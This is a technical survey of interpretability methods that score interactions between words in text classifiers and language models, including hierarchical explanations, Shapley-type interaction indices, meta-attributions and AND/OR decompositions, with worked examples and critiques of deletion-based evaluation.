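2. Take out the top group and every other group that scores within 90% of it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word to form new candidates. A candidate's place in the queue depends on its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selected groups include every word.

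Suppose "good" scores 2, "very" scores 0.5 and "very good" scores 3 (invented values). ACD adds the candidate "very good" to the queue with a priority of 3 − 2 = 1. Murdoch and colleagues' formula for the interaction also subtracts the score of "very", which leaves only 0.5. ACD's priority therefore includes the new word's own effect as well as the interaction, so a word with a strong effect of its own can join a phrase early without interacting with it.

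Singh and colleagues use the trees to diagnose errors. In one SST review, their LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. It made an error only when it combined the two phrases, which it scored as positive. This suggests that the LSTM had learned a mistaken interaction between praise and the criticism that follows it, which a list of word scores would not reveal.

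They also tested the trees on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. In one task, the students saw explanations from two LSTMs and had to pick the more accurate model. The original LSTM had 85.8% accuracy, and a copy with a quarter of its weights scrambled had 79.8%. Each question showed one review that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so the students couldn't just choose the model with the correct answer. On SST, the students did better than guessing only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the other task, the students ranked four explanations by how much each made them trust the model, and they ranked ACD significantly higher than each of the three alternatives.

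For text, people in the study trusted the model more when they saw a tree, but the study does not show that the tree helped them judge the model better than phrase scores alone did. The study was also small, with 33 answers per method on the SST accuracy question.

### Phrase scores that do not depend on the neighbours

A tree compares a phrase's score with the scores of its parts, so the result depends on what the parts' scores include. In the "never fails" example from the first section, the outputs were 0 for neither word, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +2 for both. Suppose we score a phrase by occlusion, which means hiding it and recording how far the output falls. Hiding "fails" lowers the output from 2 to −1, so "fails" scores +3. Similarly, "never" scores +4 and the whole phrase scores +2. The whole minus its parts is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5, which is the true joint effect with the wrong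 sign. The sign flips for any pair because each part's occlusion score already includes the joint effect.

Jin and colleagues therefore require that a phrase's score stay the same when the words around it change. Contextual decomposition fails this test because the phrase's share of each activation function depends on the rest of the sentence. ACD fails it because its division of the bias does. Jin and colleagues define the context-independent importance of a phrase p as

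φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x without p)],

where s is the model's score for a class and the average E runs over all texts x that contain p. Most long phrases occur only once in a dataset, so in practice they keep the actual sentence and vary only the N words next to the phrase. A language model trained on the same data supplies the replacements.

They turn this definition into two algorithms. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) samples K alternative surroundings for the phrase, runs the model with and without the phrase in each, and averages the differences. Their settings of K = 20 and N = 10 require 40 model calls per phrase. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. At each activation function σ, the phrase's share of the output is the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β), where β is its share of the input and h is the full input recorded for each sampled surrounding.

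The table gives correlations with human sentiment ratings for phrases in SST-2, and with the coefficients of a linear word-count model for single words in the relation extraction task. "Phrase alone" means running the model on the phrase without any context.

| Method | SST-2 phrases, BERT | SST-2 phrases, LSTM | Relation words, BERT | Relation words, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
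| Phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

SOC and SCD are the only methods that do well in all four columns, but simpler methods often come close in individual columns. Running the LSTM on the phrase alone matches SOC on SST-2, and plain occlusion reaches 0.76 on BERT's relation words. Sampling the surrounding words seems to help most with BERT on sentiment phrases, where SOC improves on occlusion by 0.25.

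For SST-2, Jin and colleagues placed the scores on the dataset's own grammatical trees. Relation extraction has no such trees, so they used ACD's clustering procedure with SCD scores. In one example, the resulting tree showed the phrase "a sister" followed by a person's name as the LSTM's evidence that two people are siblings. The tree from contextual decomposition missed this pattern. People who ranked the explanations by trust put SOC first for BERT on SST-2 and SCD first for the LSTM on relations.

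The context-independent score describes a phrase's usual effect rather than its effect in this review, and Jin and colleagues themselves classify their approach as a global explanation. If a model treats "fails" strangely in one sentence, averaging over other surroundings can hide the behaviour that someone wants to explain.

### Cutting the text at its weakest point

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start from the other end. Their method, HEDGE, begins with the whole text and cuts it into smaller and smaller segments. At each step it looks at every possible cut in every current segment, estimates the interaction between the two sides, and makes the cut where the interaction is lowest:

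min over segments, min over cut points: φ(left side, right side).

After n − 1 cuts, only single words remain. The tree consists of all the segments that appeared on the way.

The interaction φ is the Shapley interaction index, computed on the probability of the predicted class with the current segments as features. HEDGE averages only over combinations of neighbouring segments, on the assumption that words interact mostly with nearby words. Jin and colleagues' results give this some support, since their correlations stopped improving once N was large. Chen and colleagues set the window to two neighbours, which leaves four contexts and 16 model outputs for each possible cut. A 20-word review requires scoring up to 190 cuts across all the steps, or about 3,000 model calls if the program reuses no outputs.

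HEDGE scores a segment by running the model on that segment alone, with padding in place of the other words, and taking the probability of the predicted class minus that of the strongest other class. The surrounding words therefore cannot affect the score. This method is close to the "phrase alone" baseline in the table above, which worked well for LSTMs and less well for BERT.

Chen and colleagues compare bottom-up and top-down construction on the negative review "a waste of good performance", using the same LSTM and the same measure of interaction. The bottom-up version merges the two neighbouring segments that interact most strongly. It joins "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, in the segment covering the whole review, so the tree never shows how the two words interact. The top-down version isolates "waste of good" at an intermediate level and scores it as negative, which shows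 that "waste" reverses the sentiment of "of good".

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of segments. Bottom-up merging starts with many, so its estimates of interaction are less accurate, and an early wrong merge carries over into every later one. The window probably makes this worse, because two neighbouring segments cover much of the review near the top of the tree but only two words at the bottom. Top-down construction has a similar weakness, because if the first cut separates two words that depend on each other, no smaller segment can reunite them. They report that bottom-up merging did worse in general, but this review is the only comparison they show.

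### Deletion and cohesion scores

Most papers on hierarchies evaluate them by deletion. The experimenter removes the words that the explanation ranks highest, say the top 20%, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The average fall over many texts is called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), and higher is better. Chen and colleagues calculated it on SST and IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. They tested an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), which classifies text by detecting patterns in windows of a few words.

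They also introduced a cohesion score to test whether the words in HEDGE's top phrase belong together. They remove the phrase from the text, put its words back one by one at random positions, and measure the average drop in the predicted class's probability over 100 shuffles.

| Network | AOPC on SST: HEDGE / best rival | AOPC on IMDB: HEDGE / best rival | Cohesion: SST / IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
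| LSTM | 0.458 / 0.450 | 0.783 / 0.764 | 0.020 / 0.050 |
| CNN | 0.494 / 0.487 | 0.719 / 0.707 | 0.016 / 0.012 |
| BERT | 0.479 / 0.464 | 0.411 / 0.355 | 0.124 / 0.103 |

HEDGE had the highest AOPC in all six cases, usually by one or two percentage points. The next-best method was often a sampled version of the Shapley value, which took about 200 times as much computation. But Chen and colleagues measured AOPC by deleting single words from the bottom level of the tree. The results therefore support HEDGE's word scores but don't show whether it split the text in the right places.

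Cohesion does concern phrases. For the LSTM, ACD scored 0.015 on SST and 0.038 on IMDB, which is half a percentage point and about one point below HEDGE, respectively. I would not put much weight on gaps this small without a control that shuffles random phrases of the same length, especially since shuffling a longer phrase disrupts more of the text. BERT's cohesion could be much higher because BERT is more sensitive to word order in general.

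Nine crowd workers saw only the top phrase from each explanation and guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews. Their guesses matched the model's predictions 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. When HEDGE explained BERT instead, the guesses matched 75% of the time.

The individual trees are often the most informative part. On a positive SST review containing "never fails", HEDGE shows that BERT combines the two words but the LSTM does not, and only BERT classifies the review correctly. Another example, a negative review about a "bravura exercise in emptiness" that the LSTM wrongly rated positive, is harder to judge. HEDGE and ACD give opposite scores to each of the words "bravura" and "emptiness". Chen and colleagues prefer HEDGE's scores because they match the words' ordinary sentiment, but that is weak evidence of how the LSTM treated the words, since it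 misclassified the review.

### Joining words that are not adjacent

ACD and HEDGE can only form contiguous phrases. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that this restriction reflects how people read, not how a transformer works, since attention relates every word directly to every other word. The restriction matters most in tasks that compare two sentences. In one example, BERT must decide whether a sentence saying that a buffet is "available" implies another saying that a place "has a" buffet. The decisive words are in different sentences, so a contiguous phrase that contains them must also include the words between them.

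Their method starts with single words and at each step merges the two clusters that interact most, wherever they are. The interaction measures how much the score of each cluster changes when the other is absent. If the scores come from occlusion, this works out as twice the absolute value of

f(all) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both),

which is the discrete derivative with every other word kept. The absolute value matters. HEDGE minimises the signed index, so it tends to separate two phrases that strongly weaken each other, although they do interact.

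Building the tree for a text of n words takes about n² interaction scores, each requiring roughly three model calls. That is around 1,200 calls for a 20-word sentence and 30,000 for a 100-word text. Storing earlier outputs halves the number. The number of calls rises steeply if each score comes from a method such as LIME, which needs many samples per score.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on BERT with SST-2 and with MNLI, a set of sentence pairs like the buffet example. Averaged over both datasets and several ways of removing words, its AOPC was 62.8 percentage points, compared with 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. To isolate the effect of adjacency, they also tested a version that could merge only neighbouring clusters. It did consistently worse than the unrestricted version on both datasets, but better than random merging. The method builds its trees from the bottom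 up, so Chen and colleagues' preference for top-down construction does not hold for every measure of interaction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, replace much of the search with geometry learned in advance. Their Poincaré method places words in hyperbolic space, which has rapidly more room towards its edge, much as a tree has more branches towards its leaves. They train two matrices to do this. The first moves texts towards a point that represents their label. The second uses sentences with known grammatical trees, and arranges the words so that distances in the space match distances in the tree. Joining words j and k then has the cost

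e(j,k) = −φ(j,k) + α₁ · (distance in meaning) + ½α₂ · (depth of j + depth of k),

where φ(j,k) is the contribution of the pair to the prediction and depth is a word's distance from the centre of the grammatical space. The algorithm joins the cheapest pairs first, as in building a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points.

On Yelp reviews, building a tree this way took 2.2 seconds per text, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for the occlusion and LIME versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. These times exclude training the matrices. With 20% of words deleted, the AOPC was 0.138, compared with 0.075 for the LIME version.

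The faster method also changes what the tree means, because the pair's contribution φ(j,k) includes the separate effects of both words. Two words with strong separate effects can therefore join early without interacting. Because training teaches the second matrix to reproduce grammatical trees, a Poincaré tree that follows grammar is poor evidence that the classifier follows it. When Qian Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time from their word scores, removing the effect of deleting the word hurt performance more than removing any other component, including either kind of geometry.

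### What deletion can establish

The published AOPC values are not comparable across papers, even though they appear to be. All the values below are for BERT on short film reviews, with the top 20% of words deleted.

| Experiment | HEDGE | Non-adjacent merging | Poincaré method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zheng and Ji, SST | 0.479 | – | – |
| Ju and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.441 | 0.537 | – |
| Qian Chen and colleagues, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.134 | 0.117 to 0.195 | 0.352 |

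HEDGE's score in the last experiment is less than a third of its score in the first, and the best score in the last experiment is lower than HEDGE's original result. The datasets and trained models differ, which may explain much of the difference in scores. The older methods may also not have run at their best settings.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how much the highest possible AOPC depends on the model. They consider two toy models with four inputs. One adds up two AND conditions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other adds up two OR conditions with the same weights. Deleting one word from an AND pair removes the pair's whole effect, but deleting one word from an OR pair changes nothing. The best possible AOPC, averaged over deleting the words one after another, is therefore 0.925 for the AND model and only 0.6 for the OR model. Two of the real classifiers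 they tested on the same dataset had average upper limits of 0.3 and 0.8. The lower AOPC for BERT than for the LSTM on IMDB in the HEDGE experiments therefore doesn't show that HEDGE explains BERT less well.

To correct for this, they rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any deletion order can reach for that model and text. Finding these limits exactly means trying every order, so for longer texts they use beam search, which extends only the few most promising orders at each step. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses the same kind of search to show that anyone can obtain a high deletion score by looking for the order that maximises it. Methods that score words by occlusion already do this in part, because they rank words by nearly the same quantity that the metric measures. Chen, Zheng and Ji suspected this after leave-one-out beat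 HEDGE when few words were deleted.

Deleting words also produces text unlike the training data, so part of the fall in probability may come from the broken sentences. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) builds on a softer test that masks each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Ju and colleagues ran their experiments with both deletion and padding because the two can give different results. In an earlier paper, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), they urged researchers to stop pursuing higher scores on unreliable evaluations.

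Within one model and one way of removing words, a higher AOPC shows that a method found words whose removal matters more, but not that it found the right interactions. If "never" belongs to an AND pair worth 0.7, removing it lowers the output by 0.7, just as if "never" had that effect by itself. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to remove each word separately and then both together. The adjacency experiment by Ju and colleagues is more persuasive than most of the AOPC comparisons because it changes only the merging rule.

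### Hierarchies for large language models

For prompts of thousands of words, researchers have mostly used hierarchies to reduce the number of model calls. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, point out that top-down construction suits long texts better than bottom-up merging, but that HEDGE works only for classifiers because its scores need a margin between classes. Their framework, MExGen, uses a grammatical parser to divide the prompt into sentences, phrases and words. It scores the sentences first and then splits only a few of them further, and the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of units. If a model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar each new answer is to the original one. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) similarly narrows the search from documents to sentences to words.

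*TracLLM* (2025) searches a long context, for example one with 200 passages, for the passages behind an answer. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the K best and splits those again until single passages remain. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version that computes two scores for each group. The first is the gain in the answer's log-probability from adding the group to an otherwise empty context, and the second is the loss from removing it from the full context. The final score is the larger of the gain and twice the loss.

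The first score is high when two passages state the same fact, because each is enough by itself, even though removing either one changes little. The second is high when the answer needs both passages, because removing either one does harm, even though neither helps much alone. Before the doubling, the loss minus the gain equals the joint effect of the group and the rest of the context. TracLLM already has all four model outputs needed to report this effect, but it keeps only the larger score and so discards whether a passage was redundant or indispensable.

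## Testing pairs and small groups of words directly

A hierarchy contains only the groups that its merging or cutting rule forms. For a short text, researchers can instead calculate a joint effect for every pair of words, or for every group up to a chosen size. A pair's joint effect can change with the context, so the methods below either examine a few contexts or take a weighted average over all of them, with weights that differ by method.

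### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, examine just two contexts for each pair. In one, every other word is present, and in the other, every other word is masked. Their method, Archipelago, measures the strength of the interaction between words i and j as

ω(i,j) = ½ [ (Δ_{i,j} f(N without i and j))² + (Δ_{i,j} f(∅))² ],

where f is the logit of the predicted class and an underscore replaces each masked word. Because of the squares, a positive effect in one context can't cancel a negative effect in the other. The squares also remove the sign, so a redundant pair and a reinforcing pair can have the same strength.

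Most model outputs can be used for several pairs, so a program that stores every output can test all the pairs in n² + n + 2 model calls, or 422 for a 20-word sentence.

Archipelago then keeps the strongest pairs (three, in the text experiments) and merges those that share a word. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "bad", the three words form one group. Tsang and colleagues justify merging by noting that when a larger group interacts, every pair within it does too. But two overlapping pairs can interact without any three-way effect, so the words in a merged group don't necessarily all act together.

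Each group I finally gets the score f(I) − f(∅), the output with only that group kept minus the output with all the text masked. For "never fails" in the two-word example, the strength is 5² = 25 and the group score is 2. The group score is a phrase score, so it includes the words' separate effects. Tsang and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the interaction alone can mislead. "Bad" and "awful" in the same review are partly redundant, so their interaction is positive, which a reader could mistake for positive sentiment. Their group score is negative, as one would expect.

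On the SST film reviews, they compared the scores for BERT with human sentiment labels for phrases and with a word-count model's coefficients for single words. The last three rows of the table list measures of joint effect.

| Method | Word correlation | Phrase correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SOC | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SCD | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.74 |
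| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.13 |

A joint effect excludes the words' own effects, so it need not match the sentiment of the phrase, and the low phrase correlations in those rows are not evidence that the measures are wrong. The comparison with SOC is fairer but puzzling, because Archipelago's group score is almost the same as the "phrase alone" baseline of Jin and colleagues, who found that this baseline did clearly worse than SOC for BERT. One possible explanation is that Tsang and colleagues used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, so each method had a different set of phrases. However, they report similar results for other percentages, so this may not explain the discrepancy.

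To test whether Archipelago finds the right pairs, which these correlations do not measure, Tsang and colleagues used four artificial functions of 40 inputs with known interactions. Archipelago ranked the true pairs perfectly on all four, while the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance on three. They had designed those three functions around the contexts that Archipelago examines, so the result is only weak evidence of how well either method works on text.

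### A pair that two contexts miss

Suppose a review reads "A masterpiece. The acting never fails." Treat "masterpiece", "acting", "never" and "fails" as the features, and suppose the classifier's logit is 4 if the mask keeps "masterpiece" or all three of the other words, and 0 otherwise. These are the outputs for "never" and "fails" in each context:

| Other words kept | Neither | "never" | "fails" | Both | Joint effect |
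|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| masterpiece | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| acting, masterpiece | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

"Never" and "fails" interact only when "acting" is present and "masterpiece" is absent. Archipelago examines the first and last rows, so it gives the pair a strength of zero. It finds an interaction between "masterpiece" and each of the other three words, because either statement makes the other redundant. Merging those pairs puts all four words in one group, which hides the specific interaction between "never" and "fails".

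Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that present and masked words do not combine to create interactions among more than three features. In support, they report that the list of top pairs changed little when they added a third, randomly chosen context. But the third context contributes only a third of the average, and one random context can easily miss the relevant one. Reviews often make the same point twice, so I expect such cases to be fairly common.

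### Dividing the output among groups

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices avoid this blind spot by averaging over every context, but their values do not add up to the model's output. Several newer indices do add up to it, exactly or nearly, by dividing the output among all groups of up to k words, for a chosen k.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) starts from a rule for pure AND conditions. If the condition involves k words or fewer, that group of words gets the whole Möbius coefficient. If it involves more, its subsets of size k share the coefficient equally. With k = 2, a five-word AND worth 10 gives 1 to each of its ten pairs. For a group smaller than k, the index is therefore the group's Möbius coefficient. For a group of size k, the index also equals the group's average joint effect over random orderings of the words, measured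 each time in the context of the words that come before all its members.

Tsai and colleagues, who introduced Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf, start from prediction instead. Tsai and colleagues choose the values E_T that make the sum over the kept groups as close as possible to the model's output on every mask:

minimise Σ_S μ(S) [ f(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E_T ]².

Faith-Banzhaf gives every mask the same weight μ(S), so it has the highest R² of any surrogate that uses no group larger than k. Faith-Shapley weights a mask of size s in proportion to (n−1) / [C(n,s) · s · (n−s)], where C(n,s) is the number of masks of that size, and requires an exact fit on the intact and fully masked texts. With k = 1, Faith-Shapley reduces to the ordinary Shapley value.

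The earlier example with "never", "fails" and "impress" shows the difference. The output on the full text was 3, and the three-word group had a Möbius coefficient of 4. With k = 2, each index has to divide that 4 among smaller groups:

| Group | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| never | −1 | −1.67 | −2 |
| fails | −2 | −2.67 | −3 |
| impress | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
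| never, fails | 6.33 | 7 | 7 |
| never, impress | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Shapley–Taylor reproduces the output exactly for each word alone and for the full text, but it is off by 1.33 for every pair of words. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 0.5 on all eight masks, including the full text. Faith-Shapley is exact for the empty mask and the full text, and off by 0.67 for every single word and every pair. These differences arise because no surrogate limited to pairs can represent a three-word effect, not because of errors in the calculation.

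### Why the indices disagree

When pairs are the largest groups an index scores, a pair's value is always a weighted average of its joint effects in different contexts, so indices with different weights disagree when the joint effect varies with the context. Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the indices disagree even about the sign. Eleven people work on a task that requires at least two. Each person contributes 1, and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1. For any two people, the joint effect is +1.9 if nobody else is there, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more.

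| Index, with k = 2 | Weight on the empty context | Value of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18% | +0.10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 10% | 0 |
| Faith-Shapley | 4.5% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | 0.2% | −0.11 |

The indices that give the most weight to the empty context emphasise what two people can do together that neither can do alone, while those that give it the least weight emphasise the friction between them.

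The same differences can reverse the ranking of two pairs. For example, in a four-word text, words 1 and 2 might have a joint effect of 4 when the other two words are masked and 0 otherwise. Words 3 and 4 might have a joint effect of 0 when the other two are masked, 1 when only one of them is present, and 6 when both are. A single model can produce all these values. Shapley–Taylor ranks the first pair higher (2 to 1.33), while Banzhaf ranks the second pair higher (2 to 1).

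Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when at least half of its features are present. With three features, the joint effect of any pair is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to zero, while Archipelago squares them before averaging and so detects the interaction.

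Faith-Banzhaf is the natural choice for predicting a model's output on masked text, though, like R², it is weak on nearly complete texts. Readers can't tell from a list of "top interactions" alone which weighting produced it, so a paper should name the index and the maximum order.

### What the indices find in reviews, and how to estimate them

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shapley to a BERT model that classifies film reviews from their first two sentences. In a positive review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie", the strongest interaction was between "Never" and "forgot" (+0.82), although each word was negative by itself. In a negative review, "only" and "good" were each positive, but their interaction was −0.38. Dhamdhere and colleagues found similar effects in a convolutional network. In a sentence saying that fans of the whodunit "won't be disappointed", the negation's interaction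 accounted for 78% of the total change in the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by first using Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential words, then testing only those. This can discard a word that matters mainly through its interactions if its positive and negative contributions cancel in the word score.

Computing exact values requires running the model on every mask, which is about a million calls for 20 words, so longer texts need estimates. SHAP-IQ runs the model on random masks and uses each output in the estimate for every group, adding or subtracting it with a weight that depends on how many words the mask keeps inside and outside the group. Thies and colleagues describe it as fast but inaccurate, with errors that grow with group size. If every mask size is equally likely, their bound on the variance of the estimate for a group of k words (k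 ≥ 2) in an n-word text is proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. In a 20-word text, estimating triples as precisely as pairs could therefore take 20 times as many masks.

SVARM-IQ reduces this noise by stratification. It sorts the masks by size and by which of the group's words they keep, averages within each category, and then combines the averages. KernelSHAP-IQ replaces the averaging with weighted regression. Thies and colleagues report that it is accurate with many masks but impractical with few, because the regression has to fit so many terms. A 20-word text has 21,700 groups of up to five words, counting the empty one, and an ordinary regression needs at least as many masks as unknowns. Testing all higher-order groups therefore becomes impractical at roughly 20 features, though pairs remain feasible in longer texts.

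Tsai and colleagues measured how many model calls each index needed to reach a given accuracy for pairs of words in 15-word reviews. Faith-Shapley needed 887, Shapley–Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. However, they estimated Faith-Shapley with a regression that favours sparse solutions and the other two by sampling random orderings, so the gap may come from the estimators as much as from the indices.

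### Gradients in place of masks

When a model's weights are available, derivatives can replace many of the masks. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2020, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives each word a score, and the second measures how much each of the other words contributes to that score. The calculation uses second derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey describe the method as a continuous counterpart of Shapley–Taylor.

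Integrated Hessians needs a network with smooth activation functions, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. It also mixes the separate effects of inputs with their joint effects. In the function x + xy², the input y has no effect unless x is present, yet Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the term xy² to y alone. Integrated Directional Gradients, by Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), uses gradients to score groups of words rather than pairs.

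### How one token changes another token's score

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, combine masking with the model's internals. They start with any method that gives each token a score, and measure how the score of one token changes when others are masked. The calculation for a token i has three steps:

1. Keep i in the text and mask different sets of the other tokens.
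2. Calculate the score of i each time. With only the tokens in S and i kept, call this score φ_i(S ∪ {i}).
3. Treat these scores as a new value function and calculate the Shapley value of every other token j. This is the meta-attribution of j to i.

The score of token i when all other tokens are masked counts as its individual effect. Adding the other tokens' meta-attributions to this effect gives exactly the original score of i.

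In the earlier two-word example, with Shapley values as the word scores, "never" scores −1 alone and +1.5 when "fails" is present, so the meta-attribution of "fails" to "never" is 2.5. In the other direction, the score of "fails" rises from −2 to +0.5, also an increase of 2.5. The two add up to the joint effect of 5. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values, the meta-attribution in each direction is always exactly half of the Shapley–Taylor index for the pair.

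The two directions can differ when the scores come from gradients. For x + xy², if the score is gradient times input, y changes the score of x by xy², while x changes the score of y by 2xy². Shapley values give equal effects in both directions for the same function, so the asymmetry comes from the scoring method. Baniecki and colleagues present direction as an advantage because it shows which token influences which, but it would be risky to read the asymmetry as a fact about the order in which the model processes the words.

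For language models, they used AttnLRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs by fixed rules. They applied it to Google's Gemma 3 models, averaging the scores over up to 100 generated tokens. Since prompts often have more than 20 tokens, they estimated the Shapley values by regression, using 32(n − 1) masks for a prompt of n tokens. A 30-token prompt needs 928 masks, so the method still requires a lot of computation for masking.

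One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the meta-attributions added the pairs "is"/"vegan" and "honey"/"butter". Another prompt asks the model to classify a chest scan with "no evidence of pulmonary embolism". The score of "pulmonary" rose when "embolism" was present, but removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism". Baniecki and colleagues also highlight "chest"/"CT" and the two halves of "classify", though the latter pair is hardly informative. None of the pairs they discuss includes the negation, on which the correct answer depends. Other prompts gave the pairs "not"/"bad" and "false"/"positive", and negative values for repeated words such as "patient".

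Baniecki and colleagues also labelled two to four interacting pairs in each of 21 prompts and checked how many appeared among the strongest pairs. The comparison method added the two tokens' AttnLRP scores and took the absolute value, so it ranked pairs with opposite scores low by design. They call the language-model analysis a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would require tests of faithfulness.

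The stronger quantitative evidence comes from models that match images with captions. In one test, four pictures form a grid, and the explanation should connect each object word to the right picture. Guessing scores 0.25. When the caption contained all four object words, an attention-based score for the model CLIP reached 0.25, and the meta-attribution version of that score reached 0.90. The original score doesn't separate the words, so it could hardly do better than guessing. Two existing methods that score pairs reached 0.79 and 0.86 but took much longer to compute. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the best existing method and the best meta-attribution tied at 0.86.

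## Writing a language model's output as a sum of AND and OR conditions

An index limited to pairs has to include the joint effects of larger groups in its pair values. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and colleagues instead keep groups of every size, which limits them to studying about ten words at a time. They run the model on every possible mask of those words and rewrite each output as a sum of weighted AND and OR conditions. An AND condition adds its weight when the mask keeps every word in a group, and an OR condition does so when the mask keeps at least one of them.

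### From all the masks to a list of conditions

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe the current procedure:

1. Choose n words as features and leave the rest of the prompt in place as a fixed background.
2. Run the model on all 2^n masks, replacing the internal vector of each masked word with a fixed baseline vector. The value function is the log-odds of a target token, log(p / (1 − p)).
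3. Split each output into two parts, f(S) = f_and(S) + f_or(S).
4. Calculate the weights of all AND and OR conditions from these parts.
5. Adjust the split until the absolute weights have the smallest possible sum, then keep the conditions whose weights exceed a threshold.

The AND weights I_and(T) are the Möbius coefficients of the AND part. The OR weights use the same alternating sum on the words that a mask removes:

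I_or(T) = −Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|L|) f_or(N∖L)

Here N∖L stands for all the words except those in L. To search over splits, the researchers write f_and(S) = ½f(S) + γ_S and f_or(S) = ½f(S) − γ_S, with one adjustable number γ_S for each mask, and minimise

Σ_T |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|.

Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to push many of the weights to zero. The optimiser can also change each output by up to 1% of the difference between f(N) and f(∅), so that small fluctuations do not produce spurious conditions. For ten words, the procedure takes 1,024 model calls and 30 to 60 seconds of optimisation.

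### Redundant words as one OR condition

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates OR conditions with the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing". Suppose the logit for "negative" is 0 when both adjectives are masked and 3 when either or both are kept (invented values). The table shows three ways to split these four outputs.

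| Split | "boring" | "disappointing" | Both (AND) | Either (OR) | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the AND part | +3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Half in each part | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 6 |
| All in the OR part | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |

With AND conditions alone, each word counts fully and a negative pair term removes the double counting. The OR condition describes the same behaviour with a single weight, so the optimiser selects the last row. The number of AND conditions needed grows quickly with the number of words. If any one of five complaints is enough to make a review negative, one OR condition replaces 31 AND conditions.

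### What the matching theorem guarantees

The central theoretical result is the universal matching theorem. For every mask S, with all conditions included,

f(S) = f(∅) + Σ_{∅≠T⊆S} I_and(T) + Σ_{T∩S≠∅} I_or(T).

The proof substitutes the definitions of the weights and changes the order of summation, after which nearly all the terms cancel. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same steps for AND conditions alone.

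The proof applies to any table of outputs, whether or not a language model produced it. The conditions would exactly reproduce 1,024 random numbers, one for each way of masking ten words, for any choice of γ. The procedure fits 2^n outputs with roughly twice as many weights, so an exact match is no evidence that the model computes its answer from these conditions.

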